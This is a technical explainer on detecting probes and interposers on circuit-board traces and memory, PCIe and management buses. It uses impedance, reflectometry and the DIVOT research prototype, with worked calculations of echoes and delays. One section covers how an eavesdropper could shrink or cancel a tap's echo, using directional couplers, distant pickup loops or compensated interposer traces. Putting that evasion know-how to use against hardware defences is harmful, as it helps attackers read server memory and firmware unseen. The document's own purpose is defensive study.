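# Detecting Probes and Interposers on Circuit Board Traces and Buses by Impedance and Reflectometry

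## How signals travel on a circuit board and what a tap changes

The chips in a computer exchange data over traces, the thin copper conductors that run across and through a circuit board. Someone with physical access to the board can read that data by touching a probe to a trace or by inserting a small extra board under a memory module. Any such attachment adds capacitance, resistance or inductance to the trace. A circuit at one end of the trace can measure this change and raise an alarm. Some designs can take the measurement while the trace carries ordinary data.

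Encryption is the more familiar defence. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor), a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, recommends starting with cryptography and adding tamper detection to fill its gaps or back it up. *Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues) points out that even an encrypted memory bus carries its addresses unencrypted, because memory chips have no decryption circuit. The instrument maker Keysight (2025) describes two attacks on encrypted server memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, in which researchers tapped or tampered with the memory bus through add-on boards costing $50 to $1,000.

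### Traces as transmission lines

A voltage change takes time to cross a board. *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*, by the same University of Rhode Island group (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues), gives the speed as about 15 cm per nanosecond, half the speed of light. The speed depends on where the trace lies. For a microstrip, which is a trace on the surface above a copper plane, Analog Devices' *Microstrip and Stripline Design* (2009) gives a delay of 136 picoseconds per inch. For a stripline, which is buried between two planes, it gives 170.

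If a signal's edge (its transition from one voltage to another) is slow compared with the time the signal takes to travel the length of the trace, every point on the trace has nearly the same voltage at any moment, and the trace acts as a simple wire. If the edge is fast, the near end can finish its transition before the far end begins. The trace then acts as a transmission line, and the signal travels along it as a wave.

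Engineers use rules of thumb to decide when a trace behaves as a transmission line. Analog Devices sets the limit at a one-way delay of half the edge's rise time, so a 2-inch trace with a delay of about 270 picoseconds reaches it when edges rise in less than roughly 500 picoseconds. Diorio's *Transmission lines*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, uses a more cautious limit of a quarter of the rise time. A 5-inch trace with a 1-nanosecond edge exceeds both limits. A 100-nanosecond edge, which is ordinary on a slow management bus, would need a trace several metres long to reach either one, so the bus's own signals produce no useful echoes. A detector on such a bus has to send a faster edge of its own or measure something else.

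A line's characteristic impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a wave travelling along it. Agilent's application note *Time Domain Reflectometry Theory* models the line as a long chain of tiny inductors in series and tiny capacitors to ground, with a little resistance and leakage. The advancing edge charges each capacitor in turn through the inductor before it, which determines how much current flows for a given voltage. When losses are small, the characteristic impedance equals √(L/C), where L and C are the inductance and capacitance of a given length of line. *Measuring Parasitic Capacitance and Inductance Using TDR* (Dascher, 1996) gives the example of a four-foot laboratory cable with 300 nanohenrys and 120 picofarads, which has a characteristic impedance of 50 ohms. An ohmmeter would not read 50 ohms anywhere on that cable, because the ratio describes the moving wave.

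The geometry of a circuit board trace sets its impedance. In Analog Devices' example, a trace 20 thousandths of an inch wide and 10 thousandths above its copper plane, in common fibreglass board material, has an impedance of about 50 ohms. Narrowing the trace to about 8 thousandths raises the impedance to 75 ohms.

An echo forms wherever the line's impedance changes. Suppose a 1-volt wave on a 50-ohm line, carrying 20 milliamps, reaches a 75-ohm stretch. One volt can drive only 13.3 milliamps into that stretch, but the voltage and current must both match across the joint. A second wave travels backwards to make up the difference. In Dascher's version of this case, the returning wave is 0.2 volts and 1.2 volts continues forward. The currents match because 1.2 volts drives 16 milliamps into 75 ohms, and the backward wave subtracts 4 milliamps from the original 20.

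A probe acts roughly like a small capacitor between the trace and ground, which produces an echo with a different shape. The voltage across a capacitor cannot change instantly, so the capacitor briefly acts as a short circuit and reflects a negative wave, which fades as the capacitor charges. The edge that continues down the line also rises more slowly. Some detectors check for the echo, and others for the change in the edge's timing.

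### Measuring with echoes

Time-domain reflectometry (TDR) is the standard way to find where a line's impedance changes. In the procedure Agilent describes, a generator sends a voltage step with a very fast edge into one end of the line, and an oscilloscope records the voltage at that end. The outgoing step raises the recorded voltage to a steady level. If the line is uniform and ends in a resistor equal to its characteristic impedance, the resistor absorbs the wave and the voltage stays at that level. Wherever the impedance changes, part of the wave reflects back to the oscilloscope, raising the voltage if the impedance is higher and lowering it if the impedance is lower. An open end doubles the level, and a short circuit brings it to zero. A series inductance appears as a brief bump, and a capacitance to ground as a brief dip.

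The user converts delay into distance by multiplying the time between step and echo by the wave's speed and halving the result, because the wave travels the distance twice. The user finds the speed by timing the echo from a piece of known length. In Agilent's example, the open end of a 120 cm cable returns an echo after 11.4 nanoseconds, which gives a speed of 21 cm per nanosecond.

Precision is limited because echoes from faults that lie close together overlap. *Time Domain Reflectometry (TDR) Properties, Semiconductor Industry Failure Analysis Applications*, a student's tutorial, puts the smallest separation TDR can resolve at about half the distance the wave travels during the rise time. At 15 cm per nanosecond, that is 7.5 cm for a 1-nanosecond edge and under 3 mm for a 35-picosecond edge. Accuracy also falls with distance, because each discontinuity weakens the wave passing through it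 and reflects part of every echo returning from beyond it.

Readings from a real board are less clean than the textbook shapes. Analog Devices' *Propagation Delay Measurements Using TDR (Time-Domain Reflectometry)* (2010) describes measuring a trace on an untampered evaluation board. The round trip took 1.39 nanoseconds, or 0.695 one way, and the trace's impedance was 63 ohms where the engineer expected 50. The display also showed dips from the capacitance of a connector and a chip pin, and a bump from the connector's inductance. *TDR for signal integrity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Trieste, lists components, connectors and vias (the plated holes that take a trace from one layer to another) as ordinary sources of such features.

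An echo alone is not evidence of a tap, so a detector has to find a change in the existing pattern of echoes. The plain copper between components also contributes to this pattern, because small irregularities in width and material make the impedance vary slightly along the trace. Xu and colleagues treat this impedance profile as a fingerprint that nobody can predict or copy, which would let a chip recognise its own trace as well as detect a tap on it.

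### The buses in a server

A bus is a group of traces that chips use to exchange data, addresses, clocks or commands. The three kinds that matter here differ widely in speed and layout.

The memory bus connects the processor to its memory modules and carries the data that running programs read and write. On a DDR5 module, according to the memory maker Micron, the data lines form two independent groups of 32, and speeds start at 4,800 million transfers per second. Each group of data lines has a strobe, a timing signal that tells the receiver when to sample. Intel's *Data, Data Strobes, DM, and Optional ECC Signals* instructs board designers to match the lengths of these traces tightly, a sign of how little stray delay the bus tolerates. Data and strobe lines run directly to their chips. The clock, command and address lines follow a fly-by route past one memory chip after another, so even an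 untouched address line has a row of small loads along it.

PCI Express (PCIe) connects processors to accelerator cards, storage and network adapters. Rambus, a designer of interface circuits, explains that PCIe replaced the shared parallel bus of older machines with dedicated links between two components. A link can have one to sixteen lanes. Each lane is a serial channel made of two differential pairs, one for each direction, and each pair carries a signal as the voltage difference between two traces. PCIe requires capacitors in series with the line at the transmitter, according to Microchip's *PCI Express*. These block steady voltages, so a tamper check that relies on the direct-current resistance of the copper cannot work across the link. PCIe 7.0 reaches 128 gigatransfers per second on each lane by using four voltage levels instead of two, Signal Integrity Journal reports. Each symbol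 lasts under 16 picoseconds, during which the wave travels a little more than 2 mm.

Management buses are far slower and carry housekeeping traffic, some of it highly sensitive. I2C uses one data wire and one clock wire, which several chips share. Its faster successor, I3C, connects to the chip on a DDR5 module that stores the module's identity and settings, and through that chip to the module's power regulator. SPI has separate data wires for each direction and often connects a processor to the flash memory that holds its firmware. In many servers, one such connection serves the baseboard management controller, a small computer that operators use to control the machine remotely. These controllers typically load unencrypted firmware without checking that it is genuine, according to Harrison and colleagues, so anyone who controls that connection can control the server.

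### How taps meet the trace

A contact probe is a fine tip that touches the trace or a pin. To a first approximation, it adds capacitance to ground, although Dascher notes that some high-bandwidth probes have less capacitance but a significant resistive load. That resistance causes a lasting shift in the level of the returning signal, whereas a pure capacitor causes only a temporary dip.

A near-field probe picks up the signal's magnetic field without touching the board, usually with a small loop held just above the trace. The field induces eddy currents in the loop, which create an opposing field and slightly change the inductance of the trace. Of the attachments the Rhode Island group tried with their reflectometer, this one disturbed the line least. The probe needs a trace near the surface, because the copper planes on either side of a stripline confine the field. Analog Devices warns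 designers that traces buried this way are difficult or impossible to debug. An eavesdropper has the same difficulty and would probably probe where the signal surfaces, such as at vias, connectors and chip pins.

To make a soldered tap, an attacker scrapes off the protective coating and solders a wire to the copper. The wire forms a branch that diverts part of every passing wave. The damage is hard to undo, and Xu and colleagues found that the impedance profile was still altered after they removed the wire.

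An interposer is a board that sits between a component and its socket or solder pads, so that the signals run through it. Keysight's data sheet *W4640A and W4630A Series DDR4 BGA Interposers for Logic Analyzers* describes a commercial version for engineers that passes every signal and power connection between the memory chip and the board and brings some of the signals out to a recording instrument. The extra contacts and copper delay the signals and add several discontinuities. An interposer can also be active and change data on the way through. Harrison and colleagues describe a very small related device, demonstrated by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, that replaces a resistor in the SPI line of a management controller and changes selected 1 bits to 0s as the firmware passes through.

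The attacker may also swap the chip at the end of the line, or move a memory module to another machine to read out its contents. The trace is then intact but its load is different, so the profile changes at its far end.

A sensor on one trace detects only devices attached to that trace. *PDNPulse* (2022) makes this its main objection to sensing on traces and buses, and proposes measuring the board's power network instead.

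### Enrolment, comparison and error

Since every board has its own pattern of echoes, the detector needs a reference. A "golden" reference is taken from a trusted sample of the same design or computed from a model. It can expose tampering that happened in the factory, but it is hard to obtain, and the comparison has to allow for normal differences between boards. Alternatively, the detector can record a trusted measurement of the board it will guard, which is called enrolment. Xu and colleagues do this at manufacture or installation and store the result in the chips at both ends of the bus. Enrolment removes the problem of variation between boards, but a tap already present during enrolment becomes part of the reference. The group argues that the stored profile need not be secret, because an attacker cannot reproduce it on another trace. It does need protection from rewriting, or an attacker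 could enrol the line again with the tap in place.

After enrolment, the detector keeps measuring the line and scores how closely each result matches the reference. Noise makes the scores vary, so the designer must choose a threshold. An untouched line that scores below the threshold is a false alarm, or false rejection, and an altered or substituted line that scores above it is a missed detection, or false acceptance. A stricter threshold gives fewer missed detections but more false alarms. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, and researchers like it because it summarizes a detector's accuracy in one number.

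Xu and colleagues calculated their equal error rate (EER) by checking whether the detector could tell six untouched traces apart. The result should be read with care because this is a test of identification, and a faint probe on the right trace may well be harder to detect than a different trace. The EER threshold is also unsuitable for a monitor that runs continuously. At 1,000 comparisons a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false alarm every second. To reduce false alarms, the designer can loosen the threshold, which lets fainter taps through, or require several bad scores in a row before raising an alarm. The second option helps only against noise that differs from one measurement to the next, not against lasting changes such as the board warming up.

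Temperature is the standard example of a cause of drift, because heat changes the board material and with it the capacitance of every trace. *Physical Attack Detection and On-Demand Protection for Hardware Security* (2026), a Columbia University doctoral thesis, describes a detector for low-speed pins that handles this drift with a replica of the pin circuit on the same chip. Because of such drift, Harrison and colleagues treat tamper detection as a statistical problem, but they say the field lacks the statistics. They found few papers that measure how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of environmental or manufacturing variation.

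All of this applies both to a technician with a bench instrument and to a sensor built into the board, which Harrison and colleagues call offline and online detection. Offline, the technician connects an oscilloscope or a network analyser (which measures reflections across a range of frequencies) and compares the board with its reference once. The instrument is precise, and one inspection can catch an implant added during shipping, but not an interposer fitted the following week. An online sensor can catch later additions, but it has to fit into a small area of a chip and operate while the bus carries live traffic. The Rhode Island designs use the edges of the ordinary signals as their test steps, so the bus does not have to pause.

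## What transmission-line theory predicts about detection

Simple algebra gives the size of a tap's echo and the delay the tap adds, and shows why one sensor can easily detect a probe that another misses. The calculations below are illustrations, not measurements. They simplify real boards by assuming an ideal 50-ohm trace with a matching resistor at each end, a wave speed of 15 cm per nanosecond and a single attachment.

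### Echoes from a resistance

When a wave on a line of characteristic impedance Z0 arrives at some other impedance, Z, the voltage and current have to match across the joint. Montana State University's *Interconnect Modeling with Distributed Elements*, a set of lecture slides, solves that condition for the ratio of reflected to incoming voltage, which engineers call the reflection coefficient:

Γ = (Z − Z0) / (Z + Z0)

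Zero means no echo, and a negative value means that the echo lowers the voltage.

A tap usually sits partway along a trace, so the arriving wave has two paths open to it: the tap and the rest of the line. The rest of the line behaves like a resistor of value Z0. If the tap is a resistance R between the trace and ground (a shunt resistance), the two in parallel make Z = R·Z0/(R + Z0), and the formula reduces to

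Γ = −Z0 / (2R + Z0)

*Transmission Line Reflections at a Shunt Resistive and Reactive Discontinuity*, Bogdan Adamczyk's article in the magazine *In Compliance*, covers the case where R equals Z0, for which the formula gives an echo of one third of the incoming voltage. Adamczyk's simulations and laboratory measurements agreed with the analysis. LaMeres (2003) notes in *Logic Analyzer Probing Techniques for High-Speed Digital Systems* that 228 ohms across a 50-ohm line produces a 10% echo. A 1,000-ohm probe produces 2.4%, and a 100,000-ohm probe only 0.025%. The height of these echoes does not depend on edge speed.

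### Echo and delay from a capacitance

For most probes the resistance hardly matters, and the capacitance does nearly all the loading. Dascher works out the effect by replacing the line on each side of the capacitor with a resistor of value Z0. The capacitor charges through both resistors in parallel, so its time constant is

τ = C·Z0 / 2

For 0.5 picofarads (pF) on a 50-ohm line, τ is 12.5 picoseconds (ps).

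If the incoming step were perfectly abrupt, the echo would start at the full height of the step, with the opposite sign, and die away with that time constant. The area under the echo would equal the step height multiplied by τ. A real edge takes some rise time, t_r, and spreads the same area over roughly that time. The peak of the echo, as a fraction of the step, is therefore about

C·Z0 / (2·t_r)

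The 0.5 pF tap returns an echo of about 12.5% with a 100 ps edge and 1.25% with a 1 ns edge. The approximation is accurate only when the edge is several times longer than τ. For a 20 ps edge it gives 62.5%, whereas the full solution for a straight ramp gives about 50%.

Two older sources support this. In an example from an HP reflectometer manual, a board feature reflects 15% of a 1.8 ns edge and 7.7% of a 3.5 ns edge, so the reflection is inversely proportional to the edge's duration, as the formula predicts. Dascher measured a capacitor in the middle of a microstrip. The echo was rounded, far lower than the step, and took about 500 ps to settle, but its area still gave the correct capacitance, 2.0 pF. The area of an echo is a better measure of a tap than its peak if no other echo overlaps it.

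The tap also delays the edge that continues past it. The capacitor's voltage lags behind the rising edge by τ = C·Z0/2, so the edge reaches the far end late by about that amount. For 0.5 pF the delay is 12.5 ps, whether the edge is fast or slow. A formula in Diorio gives nearly the same delay. It multiplies the line's delay by √(1 + Cd/C0), where Cd is the added capacitance and C0 is the line's own. A 15 cm trace has a delay of 1 ns and a capacitance of 20 pF, so adding 0.5 pF lengthens the delay by 12.4 ps.

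Edge speed affects a timing sensor's precision because voltage noise shifts the moment at which an edge crosses the sensor's threshold, and the shift is larger for a slow edge. One millivolt of noise on a 0.6-volt edge causes an uncertainty of 0.17 ps if the edge lasts 100 ps, and 1.7 ps if it lasts 1 ns.

The measured delay also depends on where the sensor is. The full delay appears at the receiving end, but a timing sensor at the transmitter relies on the tap's echo returning before the edge crosses the threshold. If it does, a 12.5% dip on a 100 ps edge delays the crossing by 12.5 ps, the same as at the receiving end. With the threshold at the middle of that edge, the tap must be within about 4 mm of the transmitter for the echo to return in time. An echo from farther away can only disturb a later edge, which is quite possible on a clock line, where edges follow one another continuously.

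### Probes and interposers with realistic values

Xu and colleagues tested their memory-bus detector with an active probe of 100,000 ohms and 0.6 pF. By the formulas above, the resistance alone would produce an echo of 0.025%, while the capacitance produces an echo of 15% with a 100 ps edge and adds 15 ps of delay. A probe's high resistance at steady voltages is therefore a poor guide to its effect on fast edges. LaMeres describes a logic-analyser probe with an impedance of about 20,000 ohms at low frequencies but only 10 ohms at 3.4 GHz, where its capacitance and inductance resonate. In simulations with this 1.5 pF probe, edges of 1,000 ps were barely affected, but at 150 ps the probe's position and the line's termination strongly affected the signal.

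The lead to a tap also adds capacitance. LaMeres gives a figure of about 3 pF per inch for an ordinary 50-ohm board trace, so a side branch only 5 mm long adds as much as the active probe. Intel's *AN 958* (2023) illustrates the effect of such loads at the receiver. On a 3.125-gigabit-per-second link, replacing a 1.2 pF connector with a 2.9 pF one reduced the voltage gap between ones and zeros from 330 to 280 millivolts and raised the variation in edge timing from 27 to 43 picoseconds.

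An interposer that lengthens the path by 10 mm delays the signal by 67 ps, and echoes from everything beyond it return 133 ps late. If the added traces have an impedance of exactly 50 ohms, they produce no echo. If they have an impedance of 60 ohms, the entrance returns an echo of 9%, and the exit returns one of nearly the same size and opposite sign. A 100 ps edge is short enough for the first echo to reach its full height before the second arrives. With a 1 ns edge, the two overlap and mostly cancel, leaving about 1.2%.

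Interposers made for engineers include a resistor that limits how much the branch to the test pad loads the line. Ruckerbauer, Stumpf and Wagner (2020), in *System Level Verification and Debug of DDR3/4 Memory Designs*, give its usual value as 75 to 175 ohms and warn that reflections from the pad would otherwise disturb the signal. Without the resistor, a 50-ohm branch would at first act like 50 ohms across a 50-ohm line and reflect a third of the wave. With 175 ohms in series, it would reflect 10%. Either reflection lasts only until the wave has travelled along the branch and back, so a short branch produces a smaller reflection if the signal's edge is slow.

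A well-made interposer can cause very little signal loss. Socha, Dandy and colleagues (2015), in *Designing High Performance Interposers with 3-port and 6-port S-parameters*, examined one for DDR4 memory with an oscilloscope probe attached. At 1.2 GHz, the interposer and probe together reduced the signal by 1.05 decibels, about 11% of its voltage, and the interposer itself accounted for less than a tenth of a decibel. With the probe removed, a sensor that measured only signal loss would have little to detect, but the extra path length would remain.

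The table gives calculated values for several attachments, ignoring signs for the echoes.

| Attachment to a 50-ohm trace | Peak echo, 100 ps edge | Peak echo, 1 ns edge | Change in one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pF to ground | 12.5% | 1.25% | +12.5 ps |
| Active probe, 100,000 ohms and 0.6 pF | 15% | 1.5% | +15 ps |
| Logic-analyser probe, 1.5 pF | 35% | 3.8% | +37.5 ps |
| 1,000-ohm resistor to ground | 2.4% | 2.4% | none |
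| Interposer, 10 mm at 50 ohms | none | none | +67 ps |
| Interposer, 10 mm at 60 ohms | 9% | 1.2% | +68 ps |
| Near-field loop over 2 mm of trace, weak coupling | 0.07% | 0.007% | −0.07 ps |

### Pickup without contact

The near-field loop in the last row touches nothing and acts mainly by slightly lowering the inductance of the trace underneath. The loop and trace form a weak transformer, which reduces the inductance by at most k²L, where L is the inductance of the stretch of trace under the loop and k is their coupling on a scale from 0 to 1.

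Dascher's analysis of a series inductance gives a time constant of L/(2·Z0), so a small change ΔL produces a peak echo of about ΔL/(2·Z0·t_r). Two millimetres of 50-ohm trace have an inductance of roughly 0.67 nanohenrys. With a coupling of 0.1, the loop removes a hundredth of that inductance, and the echo from a 100 ps edge is 0.07%, nearly 190 times smaller than the echo from a 0.5 pF contact. The echo is so small because the coupling counts twice, when the trace drives the loop and when the loop acts back on the trace.

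The loop's metal also adds a little capacitance. Lower inductance and higher capacitance both reduce the trace's impedance, so their echoes reinforce each other. But they have opposite effects on delay, since lower inductance speeds the wave up and higher capacitance slows it down. By this reasoning, a reflectometer is more likely to detect a near-field probe than a sensor that only times edges is.

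### Position, averaging and distance

A sensor on a chip can record an echo without an extremely fast converter by taking one sample from each of many identical edges and shifting the sampling moment by a small step, Δt, each time. Since the echo covers the distance twice, each step corresponds to a length of trace equal to half the wave's speed multiplied by Δt. Xu and colleagues' DDR4 prototype adjusts its delay in steps of 2.44 ps, and a reflectometer with that step would record a point for every 0.18 mm of trace.

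*Sliding Edge*, an article on circuit board signals, explains that a signal is affected by the impedance averaged over the length of its edge. A smaller sampling step can locate a single isolated echo more precisely, but it can't recover detail that the edge has blurred. Signal Integrity Journal's *Which discontinuities are small enough to ignore* gives circuit designers a rule on the same basis, which compares the round-trip time across a feature with the duration of the edge.

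If the noise is random and independent from one measurement to the next, averaging N measurements reduces it by a factor of √N. For example, if a sensor has 1 millivolt of noise on a 0.6-volt signal, the near-field loop's echo of about 0.4 millivolts is lost in a single measurement. Averaging 10,000 measurements, the number of edges that Xu and colleagues count for each reading, cuts the noise to 0.01 millivolts, so the echo is forty times larger than the noise. A 1.2 GHz clock produces 10,000 rising edges in only about 8 microseconds, but each further tenfold reduction in noise takes a hundred times as many edges.

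Averaging does not remove drift. Suppose a connector on the untouched board returns an echo of 5%, and warming changes this echo by a hundredth of its value. The resulting 0.05% change is nearly as large as the loop's echo and just as persistent. If warming also lengthens a 1 ns delay by 0.1%, the edge moves by 1 ps, about fifteen times as far as the loop would move it.

Echoes weaken with distance because the trace absorbs part of the wave in both directions. High-frequency current flows mostly near the surface of the copper, which raises the trace's resistance roughly with the square root of frequency. Losses in the board's insulating material grow roughly in proportion to frequency. If a trace loses 0.3 decibels per centimetre at some high frequency, an echo from a tap 10 cm away loses 6 decibels on the round trip, which halves its voltage. At a lower frequency, where the loss is 0.1 decibels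 per centimetre, the echo keeps about 80% of its voltage. Because high frequencies fade faster, distant echoes are more spread out in time as well as weaker, which is a particular problem for the long, fast links in GPU servers.

Connectors and vias slow the edge further. Dascher compares them to low-pass filters and recommends measuring the area of the echo, which remains usable despite both the filtering and the line's losses. This works only if the echo is separate from neighbouring echoes, and a slower edge makes them overlap.

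### Whether a tap can be invisible

Xu and colleagues write that probing "unavoidably" changes the impedance at the transmitter, and LaMeres warns engineers that every way of probing affects the signal. Physics supports both claims for a tap with no power source of its own, because the tap has to take energy from the wave. If the tap is a simple resistance across the line, any loss comes with an echo, and a tap that absorbs 1% of the wave's power returns an echo of 0.5% of the wave's voltage. However, this argument doesn't set a minimum size for the effect.

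Noise in the eavesdropper's equipment limits how small the probe's echo can be. Socha and colleagues describe the trade-off in oscilloscope probes, where a higher resistance at the tip loads the circuit less but also weakens the signal, while the noise stays the same. For example, suppose a signal swings 0.3 volts either side of its midpoint, and the eavesdropper's amplifier has a 50-ohm input and 0.06 millivolts of noise. To misread only about one bit in a trillion, the eavesdropper needs a signal seven times larger than the noise, or 0.42 millivolts. A tip resistor of 35,000 ohms would provide that signal and produce an echo of 0.07%.

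In this arrangement the echo's voltage is always half the voltage that reaches the eavesdropper. The defender can average thousands of edges, while the eavesdropper has to read each bit as it passes, but the defender also has to find the echo among much larger ones that drift. The tip would also have some stray capacitance, and just 0.05 pF would reflect 1.25% of a 100 ps edge, far more than the resistor does.

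A more refined tap, the directional coupler used in microwave engineering, can draw energy from a line without causing a corresponding echo. A short conductor running beside the main line picks up part of the forward wave and, ideally, reflects nothing. The loss then appears only as a weaker signal at the receiver. Because power is proportional to the square of voltage, extracting 0.42 millivolts from a 300-millivolt signal takes two millionths of the power and lowers the signal voltage by one millionth.

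The near-field loop's echo also scales with the square of the coupling, so moving the loop back until the coupling drops from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the echo a hundredfold, to about 7 parts per million, but the eavesdropper's signal only tenfold. A loop with an inductance of 4 nanohenrys would still pick up a pulse of about 2 millivolts from each edge, some thirty times the amplifier noise assumed above. To detect the echo of 0.004 millivolts, a sensor with 1 millivolt of noise would need to average more than a million edges, and the board's own echoes would have to stay constant to within a few parts per million. In practice, moving the loop back would make it pick up more from neighbouring traces, which would be a serious nuisance to an eavesdropper on a memory bus.

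An attacker can also hide a larger load by compensating for it. *Potholes*, a column on transmission-line design, explains how to cancel the echo from a capacitive load by narrowing the trace around it, which adds inductance and reduces capacitance. In its example, 0.55 inches of narrower trace makes a 3 pF load practically undetectable with edges slower than 600 ps. Measuring the echo's area would not reveal the load either, because the echo from a fully compensated load has a total area of zero. An attacker can hardly narrow the traces on a finished board but could design an interposer with narrowed traces.

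The delay would still reveal the interposer. The column's compensated section takes 200 ps to cross, about 100 ps more than a plain trace of the same length. Without compensation, the 3 pF load would have added only 75 ps, so hiding the echo increases the delay. A timing sensor at the far end could detect this interposer, and so could a reflectometer with a faster edge.

Ordinary loads on the board can hide a tap. When LaMeres simulated a receiver with 10 pF of its own capacitance, the receiver dominated the reflections and the 1.5 pF probe had only a secondary effect, even with 150 ps edges. A detector can subtract the receiver's echo by comparing each measurement with an enrolled reference, but only to the extent that the receiver has not changed since enrollment. A 1% drift in the receiver's capacitance is 0.1 pF, so a probe at the same point that adds 0.1 pF or less could be mistaken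 for drift.

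## Experiments with a reflectometer built into the bus interface

An early use of trace impedance as a fingerprint was to detect counterfeit circuit boards. In *Robust counterfeit PCB detection exploiting intrinsic trace impedance variations*, Zhang, Hennessy and Bhunia (2015) derived a signature for each board from small manufacturing differences in its trace impedances. They compared signatures by Hamming distance, the share of bits in which two strings differ, which averages 50% for random strings. Across two sets of commercial boards and one set of their own, the signatures of different boards differed in at least 47.94% of their bits. The method needs almost no extra hardware on the board, so it also works on older designs. Hamlet, Martin and Edwards, of Sandia National Laboratories and the MITRE Corporation, also sought to detect counterfeits, by combining variations in the wiring with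 variations in the small components soldered to the board's surface.

Such a fingerprint can show that a board is not the one the buyer ordered. It can't be used to protect a running machine, because Zhang's measurement requires a bulky impedance analyser, as Xu and colleagues point out. In 2019 Tao Wei, of the Rhode Island group, and J. Huang published a way to measure a line's impedance profile, but they used a network analyser, which is too expensive to build into a computer. In 2020 the group described DIVOT (Detecting Impedance Variations Of Transmission-lines), a reflectometer small enough to fit into a chip's bus interface.

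### How DIVOT measures an echo

DIVOT records the echoes of edges that the bus already sends. Echoes from the irregularities of an ordinary trace can be weaker than the surrounding electrical noise. A bench reflectometer measures weak echoes with a fast, precise analogue-to-digital converter, which is far too large for a bus interface. Xu and colleagues instead use a comparator, a circuit that outputs 1 when the signal voltage is higher than a reference voltage and 0 otherwise. A comparator also has little input capacitance, which matters because the detector is itself attached to the trace.

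One comparison reveals very little, but noise makes repeated comparisons informative. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millivolt and the reference is 0 volts. If the echo is also at 0 volts at the chosen instant, the noise pushes it above the reference half the time, and the comparator outputs 1 in 50% of trials. If the echo is at 0.5 millivolts, the share rises to 69%. The detector counts the 1s over many repetitions of the same edge and converts their share back into a voltage:

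V = V_ref + σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of 1s, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. After 10,000 comparisons, the chance variation in p is about half a percentage point, so the voltage is uncertain by about 0.013 millivolts, roughly an eightieth of σ. Xu and colleagues call this method analog-to-probability conversion.

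The conversion fails when the signal is much larger than the noise. In the same example, an echo of 5 millivolts would produce a 0 only about three times in ten million comparisons, so the detector could hardly distinguish it from an echo of 6 millivolts. The amount of noise also varies unpredictably from chip to chip. The group therefore varies the reference voltage in a known pattern, using a digital output that drives a resistor and a capacitor to produce a roughly triangular wave.

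If the reference takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 millivolts equally often, an echo of 1 millivolt produces a 1 in 60% of comparisons, and an echo of 3 millivolts does so in 80%. The share of 1s rises by about 10 percentage points per millivolt over the whole span of the reference. The wider range reduces sensitivity somewhat, since with a fixed reference the first millivolt alone would raise the share by 34 points. The detector needs more repetitions to compensate.

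If the triangular wave had the same frequency as the bus, the reference would be at the same voltage every time the detector sampled a given point of the echo. Xu and colleagues therefore choose frequencies in a ratio of whole numbers with no common factor. In their example, the wave completes six cycles while the edge repeats five times, so the detector compares each point of the echo with five different reference voltages before the pattern starts again.

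This procedure gives the voltage at one instant. DIVOT measures the rest of the waveform by shifting the sampling moment between repetitions. A phase-locked loop, which generates clock signals with adjustable timing, moves the sampling clock in steps of 11.16 picoseconds relative to the clock that sends the data. Each step corresponds to 0.84 mm of trace, so a 25 cm trace takes about 300 steps.

The duration of the edge limits the resolution. The 0.84 mm that the group describes as sub-millimetre resolution is only the spacing between samples. The prototype sends its edges from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user can configure. The FPGA's digital pins have a typical bandwidth of 1.6 GHz, according to *A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture Using Digital I/Os* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up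 that uses the same model of FPGA board. That corresponds to a rise time of about 220 picoseconds and, by the usual rule of thumb, a smallest resolvable separation of about 1.6 cm.

A clock line repeats the same edge every cycle, but a data line carries rising and falling edges in no fixed order. The echoes of the two kinds of edge are nearly mirror images, and random data contain about as many of each, so averaging all the echoes would cancel them out. DIVOT avoids this with a trigger that checks the buffer of outgoing bits and allows a sample only when a 1 followed by a 0 is about to enter the line. In random data, one pair of neighbouring bits in four fits that pattern, so about three quarters of the bits yield no measurement.

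### A check at both ends of the memory bus

Xu and colleagues sketch how the detector could protect a server's memory. They place one copy in the processor's memory controller and another in the control logic of the memory module. Both measure the clock line, which carries regular edges from the moment the machine powers up, whether or not the processor is using the memory. After enrolment, each copy keeps comparing its measurements of the line with its own stored profile.

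A mismatch may mean that someone has replaced the module, so the processor stops normal memory operations until the profile matches again. This keeps it from accepting stale or false data, or writing secrets to the wrong device.

The module's own check is meant mainly to stop cold boot attacks, which work because chilled memory chips keep their contents for a while without power. The attacker cools the module, moves it to another machine and reads it there. To serve a request, a memory chip first opens a row of cells and then receives a column address that selects data within the row. The detector updates its measurement while the row is opening, and the module accepts the column address only if the profile matches. In the new machine, the module is connected to a different trace, so it blocks all reads and writes.

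The group did not build this two-way system, and the module would have difficulty measuring the clock line from its end. The echo of a clock edge travels back towards the processor that sent it, away from the module. The module receives only the edge itself and then echoes that have reflected twice, which are much weaker. If two irregularities each reflect 5% of the wave, the double echo is 0.25% of the original. The shape of the arriving edge also carries some information about the line, but whether that is enough to recognise one trace among many is an open question. The module could instead measure echoes of the edges it sends on the data lines, but it sends those only after it has begun to answer a read request.

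A detector on the clock line alone could catch a full interposer, which lengthens every line, but would probably miss a wire soldered to a single data line. Putting detectors on more lines would address this. The group expects the extra detectors to add little hardware because several detectors can share over 90% of their circuitry, including the phase-locked loop and the source of the triangular wave.

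Memory makers would have to add the circuit to their modules before a two-way check could work. A technician who replaced a failed module would also have to enrol the line again. Xu and colleagues left the details of how the system should respond to an alarm for future work.

### The prototype and its error rates

The group built a simpler system that emulates one lane of a bus and sends random data from an FPGA evaluation board to a custom six-layer circuit board. The custom board carries the traces, the comparator and a coupler, which separates the returning wave from the outgoing one. Six traces, each 25 cm long, served as test lines. The clock ran at 156.25 MHz, which the group chose for simplicity and stable timing.

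The low speed makes the measurement easier. Each bit lasts 6.4 nanoseconds, and an echo from the far end of the trace returns after about 3.3 nanoseconds, before the next bit begins. A DDR4 data line at 2,400 million transfers per second would send eight bits in those 3.3 nanoseconds, and the echoes of their edges would overlap. Averaging over random data would remove much of the overlap but would require more measurements.

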